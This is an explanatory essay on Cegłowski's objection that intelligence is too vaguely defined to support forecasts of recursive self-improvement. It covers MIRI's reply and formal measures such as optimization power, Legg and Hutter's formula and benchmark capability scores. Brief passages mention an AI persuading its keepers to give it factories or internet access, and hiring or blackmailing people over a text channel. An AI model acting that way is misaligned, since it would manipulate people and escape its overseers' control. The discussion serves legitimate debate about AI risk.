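# Cegłowski's "argument from wooly definitions" against recursive self-improvement

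## Cegłowski's argument and MIRI's direct reply

The argument from wooly definitions is an objection to forecasts that machines will make themselves ever smarter until they far surpass humans. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made it in a talk at Web Camp Zagreb, a technology conference in Croatia, on 29 October 2016. He published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). The objection takes up three short paragraphs and a joke. Cegłowski says that people in AI use "general intelligence" loosely, that nobody can define intelligence except by pointing to humans, and that nobody therefore knows whether a machine could keep getting more of it.

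The forecasts go back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The process he had in mind is usually called recursive self-improvement. An AI system improves itself or its successors, and the improved systems do the next round of improving. An intelligence explosion happens if that process speeds up until machines far surpass humans.

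Cegłowski was arguing against a later and much longer version of the case, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, quotes Good's passage and takes matching humans in general intelligence to mean having common sense and "an effective ability to learn, reason, and plan" across a wide range of domains. He defines a superintelligence as a mind whose "cognitive performance" is far above that of humans in nearly every domain that matters. Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, begins an interview with Bostrom about the book from this definition. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had earlier defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The change matters a little here because "smarter" is closely related to the word in dispute, whereas "cognitive performance" is about what a mind can get done,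 though still with humans as the yardstick.

Cegłowski sets out Bostrom's case as six premises. First, thinking minds exist, so minds are possible. Second, the brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter. Third, the space of possible minds is large, and no physical law limits minds to the human level. Fourth, computers are still far from their physical limits. Fifth, an artificial mind would work at electronic speeds and could move to a new design without years of schooling. Sixth, whatever goals an AI has, it will want to be a better AI, so it will engage in recursive self-improvement, redesigning itself repeatedly, and at electronic speeds this could happen very quickly.

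### What the passage claims

Cegłowski packs four claims into his few lines on definitions, and they would do quite different kinds of damage if they were true.

Cegłowski begins by saying that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, the ability to understand and model human behavior, proficiency with language, or the ability to predict the future correctly, depending on context. That seems right as a description of how people talk. Having several meanings is a problem only when an argument changes the meaning of the term from one step to the next, which logicians call equivocation. For example, someone might reason that machines will soon match humans in intelligence because they're becoming fluent, and that anything as intelligent as its designers can improve on their design. This reasoning uses "intelligence" to mean fluency in the first claim and skill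 at AI design in the second.

Cegłowski's parody of Bostrom illustrates the problem, though he doesn't point it out. A team builds a robot to tell jokes. As the robot gets funnier and develops good instincts about humor, the designers start listening to its advice. One weekend it recompiles itself repeatedly, working on the part of itself "that's good at optimizing". By Monday its jokes are lethal. Nothing in the story explains how a robot with a sense of humor became good at software engineering.

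Good's argument doesn't have this fault. He defines his machine as better than every human at every intellectual activity, and machine design is one of those activities, so he can conclude, without any change of meaning, that it could design better machines. But this assumes a lot at the start, because his machines surpass people at everything *before* the explosion begins. A forecast in which machines surpass humans through self-improvement also needs a reason to think that machines good at AI research will build machines that are good at most other things too.

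Cegłowski finds it "particularly suspect" to claim that anything sufficiently smart could emulate any less intelligent being, including its human creators, however different their mental architecture. A fast processor can imitate a slower one step by step, even one of a quite different design, because engineers know exactly what the slower chip does. Cegłowski doubts that minds are like that. He returns to the point with the example of Stephen Hawking, who knows a lot about feline behavior and is far more intelligent than a cat, but can't talk a cat into a carrier if it doesn't want to go. Given a big enough gap, Cegłowski says, there's no guarantee that a machine could "think like a human" any more than people can "think like a cat".

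If he's right, a superhuman machine might be bad at predicting and manipulating people. That would matter a good deal for scenarios in which a machine persuades its keepers to give it factories or an internet connection, but very little for self-improvement. An AI system that improves AI systems has to understand code and test results, and it can find out what a new version does by running it. It never needs to simulate a person, so it could in principle be an excellent designer of programs without knowing what people are like.

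Bostrom's usage complicates this slightly. In the conversation with Fitch, he counts understanding what other people think and want as part of "cognitive performance", so a machine that lacked it would fall short of superintelligence by definition. That doesn't refute Cegłowski. It leaves open that recursive self-improvement might produce superb engineers that are hopeless psychologists, and "superintelligence" would then be the wrong word for them. (They might still be dangerous.)

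Cegłowski's next claim bears most directly on self-improvement. Without a definition of intelligence, he writes, "we don't even know if it's a quantity that can be maximized". This raises two separate worries. The first is that intelligence may not be a quantity at all. If one mind is better at proofs and another at negotiation, there may be no fact about which has more intelligence, and then "ever more intelligent" and "intelligence explosion" have no clear meaning. The second is that intelligence may be a quantity with a maximum not far above the human level. The phrases would then make sense, but an intelligence explosion would stop soon after passing that level.

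Either could be so. But the lack of a definition supports the worry less than it seems to. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) quotes the physicist Milan Ćirković, who points out that mathematicians properly defined "number" in the modern sense only in the twentieth century, after axiomatic set theory, though people had been counting long before then. Still, nobody needed set theory to be sure that seven is more than five, whereas the ordering is what's in doubt with intelligence. So Cegłowski still has a weaker point, that anyone who talks of intelligence growing and growing needs to explain what is growing.

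Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require a scale of intelligence, because a machine that beats humans in virtually every domain is ahead of them however one weights the domains. The definition is less useful for comparing superintelligent machines with each other, since one may beat another in some domains and lose to it in the rest.

Cegłowski's remaining claim is that human-level intelligence "could be a tradeoff". He suggests that existential despair might cripple anything significantly smarter than a person, or that such a mind might spend all its time in Buddha-like contemplation. He also jokes that it might spend its time blogging about the risk of hyperintelligence. A tradeoff would be the strongest objection in the passage because it would explain why self-improvement stops. Each gain in intelligence would take away something else the mind needs, until it no longer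 improved anything. This objection doesn't depend on the lack of a definition of intelligence. It even presupposes that "significantly smarter than a human being" means something, which Cegłowski had just put in doubt.

But his examples are all failures of motivation, not ability. Elsewhere in the talk he makes the same point with a former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. If a machine behaved like that, its makers would presumably try a different design, and the successor could do the improving instead. To stop recursive self-improvement altogether, the tradeoff would have to affect every design anyone could reach, and Cegłowski offers no reason to expect this.

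Cegłowski makes another argument, under a separate heading, directly against recursive self-improvement. He says he can't point to the part of his brain that is "good at neurosurgery", operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived. Brains are too interconnected for that, and artificial intelligence may be as well. This is a doubt about engineering, which one could hold even with a perfect definition of intelligence.

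### How much ignorance can show

Cegłowski doesn't say that machines much smarter than people are impossible. He writes "we don't even know", "for all we know" and "maybe". When he lays out Bostrom's premises, he grants several points in his own voice. He says that someone who had only seen cheetahs might think nothing could go faster, but would be wrong, because evolution had no direct path to the motorcycle but did produce people who could build one. In the same way, there may be minds "vastly smarter than our own" that evolution on Earth can't reach but engineers can. He sees no reason to think that humans are near the natural limit. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and he calls this an empirical question that nobody knows how to answer. These figures are open to his own objection about definitions, since he doesn't say what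 scale they are measured on. He also accepts that the physical limits to computation are high enough to allow decades of further doubling.

Cegłowski is therefore attacking confidence that an intelligence explosion will happen. He describes Bostrom as arguing that, given modest assumptions, one is "both dangerous and inevitable", and pleading ignorance is a good reply to "inevitable". It is a much weaker reply to the claim that an intelligence explosion might well happen, which is also in Bostrom's book. Bostrom writes that the prospect would deserve the utmost seriousness even if people knew it had only "a moderately small probability", and he adds that they don't know this. Not knowing whether intelligence can keep increasing is no reason to put that probability near zero.

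The story that opens Cegłowski's talk supports the same point. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and they calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because the laws governing nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. He thinks the study of the mind has nothing comparable and is at about the stage of alchemy in the seventeenth century. He may be right, but if the physicists had understood nitrogen no better than alchemists did, they would have had little reason to think the test was safe.

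### MIRI's reply

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, published a point-by-point reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, on 13 January 2017. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* credits it to Matthew Graves, who had just joined as a staff writer. MIRI's website now lists the author as Matthew Gray, presumably the same person. Graves counts twenty-two arguments in the talk and answers the argument from wooly definitions first.

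Graves reads Cegłowski's argument as a charge of equivocation. In his paraphrase, many arguments for working on AI safety depend on a trick in which "A implies B" and "B implies C" both seem obvious, and the arguer concludes that A implies C, even though "B" means something different in each step. Graves agrees that a lot of "low-grade futurism" does this, but he isn't aware of any place where Bostrom does. He says the best arguments do depend on some vague terms, because nobody has a good formal understanding of many of the concepts involved, but that vagueness is not the same as equivocation.

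That distinction is sound. A vague term has one meaning with unclear edges, and the 2013 MIRI post, which Graves footnotes, gives a good example in "self-driving car". Nobody could say precisely whether the term covered a car that followed a buried cable, a modified 1955 Studebaker that could detect obstacles and brake for them but could make only pre-programmed turns on its own, or the Navlab car that drove itself for 98.2% of a 1995 trip across the United States. Engineers made progress anyway, since they could measure accident rates, speed, and how often a car got stuck.

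Equivocal terms cause a different problem. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, an online essay on the word, uses the old riddle of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it. The answer depends on whether "sound" means vibrations in the air or an experience in somebody's head, so two people can disagree about the riddle while agreeing on every fact. Bostrom gives an example closer to the subject. He tells Fitch that "empathy" can mean understanding what others feel or caring about it, and that psychopaths are often good at understanding others' pain but unmoved by it. An argument that a superintelligence would be kind to humans because it would surpass them in empathy would equivocate between these two meanings.

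Graves says he knows of no instance where Bostrom makes the same slip with "intelligence", but he doesn't work through a passage of the book. A little evidence does favor Bostrom. In his first chapter he drops the word "singularity" because people have used it in "many disparate senses", so he at least watches for this problem in related words.

In Cegłowski's summary of Bostrom, the runaway begins as soon as a computer reaches human-level intelligence. If "human level" has no clear boundary, neither does that moment, and a forecast of when it will come is hard to check. Researchers had raised similar objections for years. Pat Hayes, a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to say when human-level AI would arrive because he did not accept the notion as meaningful. The AI scientist Alan Bundy thought the concept not "well formed". The 2013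 post quotes both. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, calls it an "embarrassing fact" that nobody understands what they mean by "intelligence", and concludes that predictions of strong AI are very uncertain. These critics object to the vagueness of the terms, not to a switch of meaning partway through an argument, and the same is mostly true of Cegłowski.

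Graves's second defense is better than his first. He thinks the debate would change little if people paraphrased terms like "general intelligence" instead of using them, so he tries it. The essay on the falling tree recommends the same technique, modeled on a party game in which players must describe baseball without saying "bat" or "hit". His restatement goes roughly as follows.

The human capacities that help with one kind of cognitive problem often help with others. People who have more working memory or think faster do better at almost every demanding mental task. Whatever makes humans better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and pharmaceuticals evolved for quite different problems, and the brain has no separate modules for marine engineering, particle physics and biochemistry. Such general abilities look useful for strategic planning and for inventing technology,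 and therefore for winning conflicts, since even designing and aiming a rifle are cognitive tasks.

Graves then turns to self-improvement. He says people can learn, but have only a limited ability to improve their ability to learn. With computers, better hardware and software make the next improvements in hardware and software easier to produce. The loop in which people use chips to make better chips is already much more impressive than the loop in which people make better people, and the loop in which machine learning algorithms help make better machine learning algorithms had only just started in early 2017. In his terms, the returns to cognitive work spent on getting *more capacity for cognitive work* are much higher for computers than for people. Machine minds are also easier to redesign and copy, and people may be able to hand the redesigning over to AI systems.

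This answers the complaint about many meanings. Graves never has to choose among Cegłowski's five senses, and a reader can check each step without asking what intelligence really is. He also replaces a possible shift in meaning with an explicit empirical claim that the abilities which matter for AI design come with abilities that matter elsewhere. That claim could be false of machines even if it's true of people, but a critic can now test it.

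Graves doesn't address emulation until he gets to the arguments about cats. There he argues that a machine wouldn't need to emulate other minds, but he doesn't defend the idea that a smart enough mind can emulate any other. He says people are easier to persuade, hire or blackmail over a text channel because they are far more social than cats and act on chains of reasoning, so an AI system that needed a cat in a carrier could pay somebody to put it there.

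Graves also answers the tradeoff argument indirectly. Replying to the story of the roommate, he says that companies have obvious profit incentives to build systems that solve a wider variety of problems more quickly and reliably, and no such incentive to build the perfect player of World of Warcraft. This answers the worry about laziness, provided that developers can train it out, but it doesn't show that very high ability comes without drawbacks. His remark about working memory is evidence against a steep tradeoff within the human range, where more of one mental ability seems to help with nearly everything, but Cegłowski was asking about minds well outside that range.

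Graves also points out that Bostrom claims only that self-improvement is a useful subgoal for many goals, if it's feasible, not that every general intelligence will want to improve itself. This weakens the roommate as a counterexample, since one unambitious mind is compatible with "many". But Cegłowski's doubt about quantity concerns whether self-improvement is feasible, and the restatement does least to answer that doubt. The phrases "more capacity" and "higher returns" make sense only if there is something for a machine to have more of. If cognitive capacity is a bundle of skills that can rise and fall separately, returns need a unit of measurement, just as intelligence did.

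Near the end of the reply, Graves lists five propositions and says that if he stopped believing any of them, he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One is that more computational ability is useful for self-improvement, and that this can produce a feedback loop "with doubling times closer to weeks than to years". This is a bold claim, and it could be checked if it specified what doubles. One candidate from the 2013 post, which Graves leaves in his footnote, is the power to achieve goals across many kinds of environment, divided by the resources used.

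## Intelligence defined as optimization power

The definition in Graves's footnote goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) defines optimization power as how small a target an agent hits when it steers the world toward what it prefers, measured in bits. (Bostrom uses the same phrase for the effort that goes into improving a system.) Cegłowski thought nobody could define intelligence except by pointing to humans, but Yudkowsky defines his measure without referring to them.

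### Counting the outcomes

The measure needs a set of possible outcomes and the agent's preferences among them. First, rank the outcomes by those preferences. Next, count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, including that one, and divide by the total number of outcomes. This gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Finally, take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. If there are N outcomes, and k of them are at least as good as the one achieved, then

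optimization power = log2(N / k) bits

Suppose an agent has 1,024 candidate programs that do the same job. It wants the fastest and picks the fourth fastest. Four programs are at least as fast as its choice, so a random pick would do as well 4 times in 1,024, or once in 256. Since 256 is 2 to the power 8, the agent has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. Each further bit halves the chance that a random pick would do as well. Picking the fastest program would have been 10 bits, the maximum for this list.

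Yudkowsky takes logarithms because the outcomes he cares about are very rare. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

Optimization power depends only on how the options rank, not on how far apart they are. Moving from the fourth-fastest program to the fastest adds two bits, whether the fastest runs in half the time or saves only a thousandth of a second. So a system could gain bits while the programs it chose hardly got any faster.

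The score also depends on which other programs are on the list. If we add 3,072 broken programs, all worse than the working ones, the same choice is among the best 4 of 4,096 and scores 10 bits instead of 8, though the agent did nothing different. One reader complained in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that the figure seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem space.

Yudkowsky answers this by not always counting outcomes equally. He says each should be weighted by how probable it would be if nothing were optimizing. If broken programs would often have turned up without the agent, the agent deserves credit for avoiding them. If other software would have thrown them out anyway, they get no weight and the score goes back to 8 bits. But somebody has to decide what would have happened without the agent, and the answer often isn't obvious. Yudkowsky thinks people say that AI has made no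 progress partly because their baseline is whatever a person would find without effort, so a machine gets no credit for reaching it.

A similar problem arises if the preferences can be chosen after the outcome is known. Any sequence of 30 coin flips would count as 30 bits of optimization by an agent that wanted exactly that sequence, so an optimizer could be found anywhere. Yudkowsky's remedy is to assume an agent only if doing so shortens the total description of what happened, including the statement of the agent's preferences. In the coin example, stating the preference takes about as many bits as listing the flips, so assuming an agent doesn't shorten the description.

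Even with the list and the preferences settled, the number of bits doesn't measure difficulty very well. A reader named Toby raised this in the discussion of Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). One task is to output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Another is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the song is obviously harder for a person or a programmer. Yudkowsky replied that the uniform string really would be harder for someone who could only try strings at random and learn whether each one qualified. It looks easy because people see at once that a very short program will produce it. That's fair, but it means that the number of bits measures how rare a good outcome is, and a searcher also benefits from clues about where to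 look. AI researchers get a lot of clues, since they can usually test how well a new system did and not just whether it was the best possible.

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems. He treats the exact calculation as a gold standard that practical methods approximate. So he can say what "more intelligent" means without being able to measure a real machine's optimization power.

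### Dividing by resources

Another reader pointed out that rich people can also achieve unlikely goals. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2013 MIRI post as the institute's executive director, addresses this problem in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*. He writes that he could achieve his goals in many more situations if Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, but he doubts that anyone would call him more intelligent. He therefore defines intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Yudkowsky has another reason for dividing by resources. Natural selection has produced impressive organisms, but it took 3.85 billion years, and he thinks human engineers would do vastly better with that much time and that many experiments.

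Both also require that the ability extend across many kinds of problem. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person who watches them can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Combining these requirements gives "efficient cross-domain optimization", which MIRI adopted as its working definition of intelligence.

Dividing optimization power by the resources used is difficult because there is more than one kind of resource. Suppose agents A and B each achieve 8 bits on the same problem. A uses 8 processor-hours and 2 kilowatt-hours, while B uses 2 processor-hours and 4 kilowatt-hours. B is more intelligent if we divide by processor-hours (4 bits per processor-hour to A's 1), but A is more intelligent if we divide by kilowatt-hours (4 bits per kilowatt-hour to B's 2).

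If both resources were converted into money, the ranking would depend on their prices. A would rank higher if a kilowatt-hour cost more than three processor-hours, and B would rank higher if it cost less. But it would be odd if A became less intelligent because the price of electricity fell. Yudkowsky considers market prices and rejects them, on the grounds that somebody still has to do the valuing and may do it stupidly. Prices also can't be used to measure how smart a whole economy is, for example, because the economy sets them.

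The economist Robin Hanson had told Yudkowsky that simply dividing optimization power by resources made little sense, and Yudkowsky largely agrees. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetic operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he suspects that the 80-bit mind is better designed. Forty extra bits make the target about a trillion times smaller, and the 80-bit mind hit it with only twice the work, which supports his suspicion.

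Yudkowsky eventually calls the division "handwaving" and says he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds have no ranking. An agent that achieved 8 bits with 2 processor-hours and 2 kilowatt-hours would rank above both A and B whatever the prices were, but A and B would stay unranked relative to each other.

This retreat weakens the case for self-improvement less than one might expect. A series of improving machines only requires each version to do better than its predecessor with the same resources, even if some unrelated machine can't be placed in the series. Graves's prediction about doubling times does need a number, though, and bits are an awkward choice. Going from 8 bits to 16 doubles the number of bits, but the outcome goes from one in 256 to one in 65,536, which is 256 times less likely.

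Dividing by resources also leaves out part of what worries people. If an AI system gained control of a hundred times as many processors and achieved more with them, its efficiency might not change, so by this definition it would be no more intelligent. It could still be much more dangerous and much better at AI research. Graves's feedback loop includes better hardware as well as better software, so it works partly by increasing resources.

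### How much precision is enough

Muehlhauser admits that MIRI's definition is imprecise. In the MIRI post he quotes Bertrand Russell's view that nobody can start with anything precise and that precision comes "as you go along". He adds that because the square root of minus one gave correct results, mathematicians used it for about two hundred years before they worked out what it meant. He also extends the self-driving car example to Google's cars, which by 2013 had covered over 500,000 miles without an accident under computer control but still had trouble with snow and difficult merges. He's glad that nobody waited for a definition before discussing these machines seriously.

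This is a good defense of working on a subject with a vague name, but a weaker defense of forecasts. Engineers disagreed about how much a car had to do by itself to count as self-driving, but they broadly agreed on the goal of getting somewhere safely without a driver. With intelligence, people disagree about which abilities count and how much. Muehlhauser concedes something close to this in a footnote, saying that AI researchers have many precise measures of performance but can't easily tell how much each contributes to general intelligence.

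Defining intelligence through performance lets Yudkowsky ask what a machine can do without first deciding whether it is conscious, or whether it thinks or merely calculates. He compares a test based on human abilities to a "Fly-Q" test for aircraft, standardized on the average pigeon. He also reviewed a catalogue of 71 definitions of intelligence and judged that the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists were black boxes with human parts inside. By his count, Cegłowski's complaint was correct for three-quarters of the 71. The other 18 came from AI researchers, and one of those has a full mathematical version.

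### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, begin much as Cegłowski does, with the remark that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter were AI researchers who wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies and chatbots alike. An IQ score wouldn't do, because it compares a person with a group of other people, and machines might differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. They settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Since nobody can explain a goal to a rat, psychologists use rewards, and Legg and Hutter do the same for machines. Their formula is:

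Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".
- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- Σ means adding up over every environment that a computer program could generate, provided the total reward can't exceed 1.
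- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a chosen reference machine.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) therefore sets the weight of each environment. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of slightly less than a millionth. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones. This weighting solves the problem of combining domains, but the formula has no term for resources, so a slow, wasteful agent scores as well as an efficient one that takes the same actions.

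It also gives a direct, if slightly odd, answer to Cegłowski's doubt about whether intelligence is a quantity that can be maximized, because it defines intelligence as a quantity with a maximum. The weights add up to no more than 1 and no environment gives a total reward above 1, so no agent can score above 1. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier and that no real computer could run, has the highest score. An agent that scored 0.6 could never double its intelligence. But nobody knows what people would score, and a small rise near the top might matter a great deal in practice, so the maximum gives no reason to expect self-improvement to stop soon.

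Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. Finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program generates the same environment, and some shorter programs may run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for determining which programs will stop.

The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem, because it can change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose environment X takes 3 bits to describe on one machine and Y takes 5, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that collects full reward in X and none in Y then scores four times as much across the pair as an agent that does the reverse. Another machine may have a short command for Y and need a longer program for X. If the two lengths swap, the second agent scores four times as much as the first. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*,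 that an AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another, and that any computable agent scores close to the maximum on some machine. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

Picking an ordinary reference machine and sticking to it avoids the sillier results, but no theorem determines which machines are ordinary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think any single score will have this problem. They accept that general intelligence is roughly the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they deny that there's a non-arbitrary way to weight the goals and environments, so for any model that yields a score, an equally plausible one will yield a very different score. Muehlhauser had illustrated the narrowness of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, by saying that it would be helpless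 if someone dropped it in a lake. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call that unfair, because people are helpless in the deep sea and in interstellar space, and a dolphin could call them narrow by the same reasoning.

They also point out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if it can be measured on a numerical scale. The weaker claim, that each new machine will outperform the last at nearly everything, requires only Yudkowsky's partial ordering.

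### Hanson's "betterness explosion"

Hanson, by contrast, thinks the definition is clear enough but so broad that an explosion in the thing it defines would be very surprising. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011, reprinted in *Our Future*), he imagines someone who discovers the basics of a theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organized, and to improve the theory itself. After several rounds, this person can start a better business or raise a better army, and soon rules the world. Nobody worries about this, because nobody expects one theory to cover all the ways in which things can be better. But Hanson argues that "intelligence", as people use it when they talk about an explosion, pretty much means mental betterness. Making something broadly smarter means improving a great many useful capabilities, which is usually slow. He allows an exception for removing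 a handicap, as when a drugged person sobers up and gets better at everything at once.

In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 essay in the same collection, Hanson defines intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. MIRI's definition is similar but also divides by resources. Hanson argues that an average isn't a part of a machine that anyone can work on.

The natural reply is that many abilities may depend on one mechanism, which somebody could improve. Learning general rules from examples helps with chemistry, chess and programming, so a better way of learning could improve all three. Better hair and better investments share no such mechanism. Graves's observation about working memory seems to support this reply.

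Hanson had already explained why it might not. Suppose the mind has ten modules that vary independently in quality from person to person, and each task uses six of them. Any two tasks must then share at least two modules, so people with good versions of the shared ones will tend to do better at both. Scores would correlate across the population even without a common mechanism to improve, so the human evidence fits either view. Language models are better evidence for the reply, because developers have improved their translation, programming and mathematics together by training them on more data with more computing power, without inventing a new module for each. That makes "betterness" look like a poor comparison, though it doesn't show that a model could find the next such improvement itself.

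Hanson also objects to something narrower than recursive self-improvement. He finds it plausible that machines will eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks and that economic growth will speed up a lot as a result. But he doubts that one small project could go from weaker than a person with ordinary tools to stronger than the rest of the world within weeks. His objection mostly wouldn't apply to an intelligence explosion spread across many companies, each using the others' improvements.

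The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection in 2021, arguing that the usual case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the premise that superintelligent machines will escape human control is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Optimization power fits his reply well because it takes the agent's preferences as given, and designing a better machine mostly requires finding means.

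### Whether the quantity can keep rising

Agreement on a set of problems, a baseline and a way to account for the resources used would give "more intelligent" a definite meaning. It still wouldn't follow that the next improvement would be easier for a more intelligent machine to make.

A reader called antigonus explained the gap in a comment on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), which Muehlhauser posted under the name lukeprog. Let f(x, y) be the difficulty, perhaps in years of work, for a designer of intelligence x to build a machine of intelligence y. Smarter designers plausibly do a given job faster, so f(x, y) falls as x rises and y stays the same. An explosion requires f(x, x + 1) to fall fairly quickly as x rises, so that each designer takes less time to surpass itself than the previous one took. Antigonus complains that people often confuse the two claims, and cites a paper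 by Bostrom as an example.

A machine can be faster than people at building the next machine even as progress slows. As a hypothetical example, suppose people at level 100 need one year to build a machine at level 101 and would need four years to build one at level 102. If the level-101 machine can build a level-102 machine in two years, it is twice as fast as people at the same job, but this step still takes twice as long as the step from 100 to 101. If each later step also takes twice as long as the one before, machines keep improving themselves while progress keeps slowing.

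The philosopher David Chalmers offered some evidence that design ability rises steeply with intelligence. His example was that Turing could design a basic computer and an average person could not. Antigonus answers that a basic computer is still less intelligent than an average person, so the example is weak evidence about designers creating something more intelligent than themselves.

Yudkowsky's own measure shows why later improvements might be harder to find. If the 1,024 programs were designs for an AI system and the current design ranked 513th, half of them would be better, and a random pick would find an improvement about once in two tries, which is a one-bit problem. If the current design ranked fourth, only three would be better, and a random pick would find one about once in 341 tries, which is a problem of more than eight bits. An improved system may be good enough to supply the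 extra bits, and it may also think of designs that weren't on the list. Whether it does so faster than improvements become scarce depends on AI research and can't be settled by a definition of intelligence.

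## Intelligence defined as measured capability

People who track AI progress usually give models tests and count the right answers, and rarely try to calculate optimization power. This suggests another reply to Cegłowski, which is to set aside intelligence as an inner trait and discuss only capability, meaning what people can observe a system do on stated tasks under stated conditions. An examiner can mark a mathematics test without knowing what intelligence is. Saying that one system is more capable overall is harder, because it requires combining the results of many tests.

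### Fitting a capability score

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines benchmark results into a single capability score for each model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. No single benchmark can compare models across many years, because two recent models may both get nearly everything right on an old one, and two old models may both get nothing right on a new one.

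Ho and colleagues assume that every model m has a capability C, that every benchmark b has a difficulty D on the same scale, and that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The slope α_b is steeper for a benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard. If the slope is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one two units above scores 88%.

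This makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose benchmark X has difficulty 0 and both slopes are 1. Model P scores 88% on X, so its capability is 2. P scores 50% on benchmark Y, so Y's difficulty must also be 2. Model Q has only taken Y and scores 73%, which puts it at 3. Model R has only taken X and scores 73%, which puts it at 1. Because P took both tests, we can tell that Q is two units ahead of R.

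Real scores never agree this neatly, so a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They found that the best models' capability had risen by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

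The formula doesn't include humans. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, and the scale has no upper limit. But every benchmark has a maximum score, so if a model got everything right on every benchmark, its scores would give only a lower limit on its capability until someone wrote harder problems.

### An order and a scale

Cegłowski doubted that intelligence is a quantity that can be maximized, but maximizing something only requires being able to tell which of two versions is better. A developer can keep the better version, change it and compare again, without knowing how much better it is. Geologists similarly rank minerals by which one scratches which, and they can find the hardest mineral in a box without measuring hardness in any unit.

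Capability provides at least the partial ordering that Yudkowsky fell back on, and once people agree on the benchmarks, a capability score ranks the pairs that the partial ordering leaves unranked. This mostly resolves the worry that there is nothing to maximize, but not the separate worry that the maximum might lie just above human level, since an ordering can have its maximum anywhere.

A ranking of models by capability is not enough to show that capability "explodes". If a model family starts with capability equal to the difficulty of a benchmark with slope 1, and gains one unit a year, its yearly scores are 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Progress seems to be slowing down, although capability is rising in a straight line. The number of right answers for each wrong one is about 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20, which is exponential growth. All three measures describe the same models and the same answers, and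 they give the same ranking.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this affects nearly everything people say about the pace of AI. Calling progress exponential, or a new model a big leap, requires an interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each additional degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability is such a scale, because each one measures something related to capability and may give a distorted picture of capability itself.

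Ho and colleagues' capability score only partly answers Cegłowski's argument. They can add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiply both by a constant and divide the slopes by it, without changing the predictions, so it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is some number of times as capable as GPT-4. A straight-line trend would stay straight under those changes, but its straightness depends on the logistic curve, which they chose for simplicity. A different formula on an unevenly stretched scale could fit the same benchmark scores equally well.

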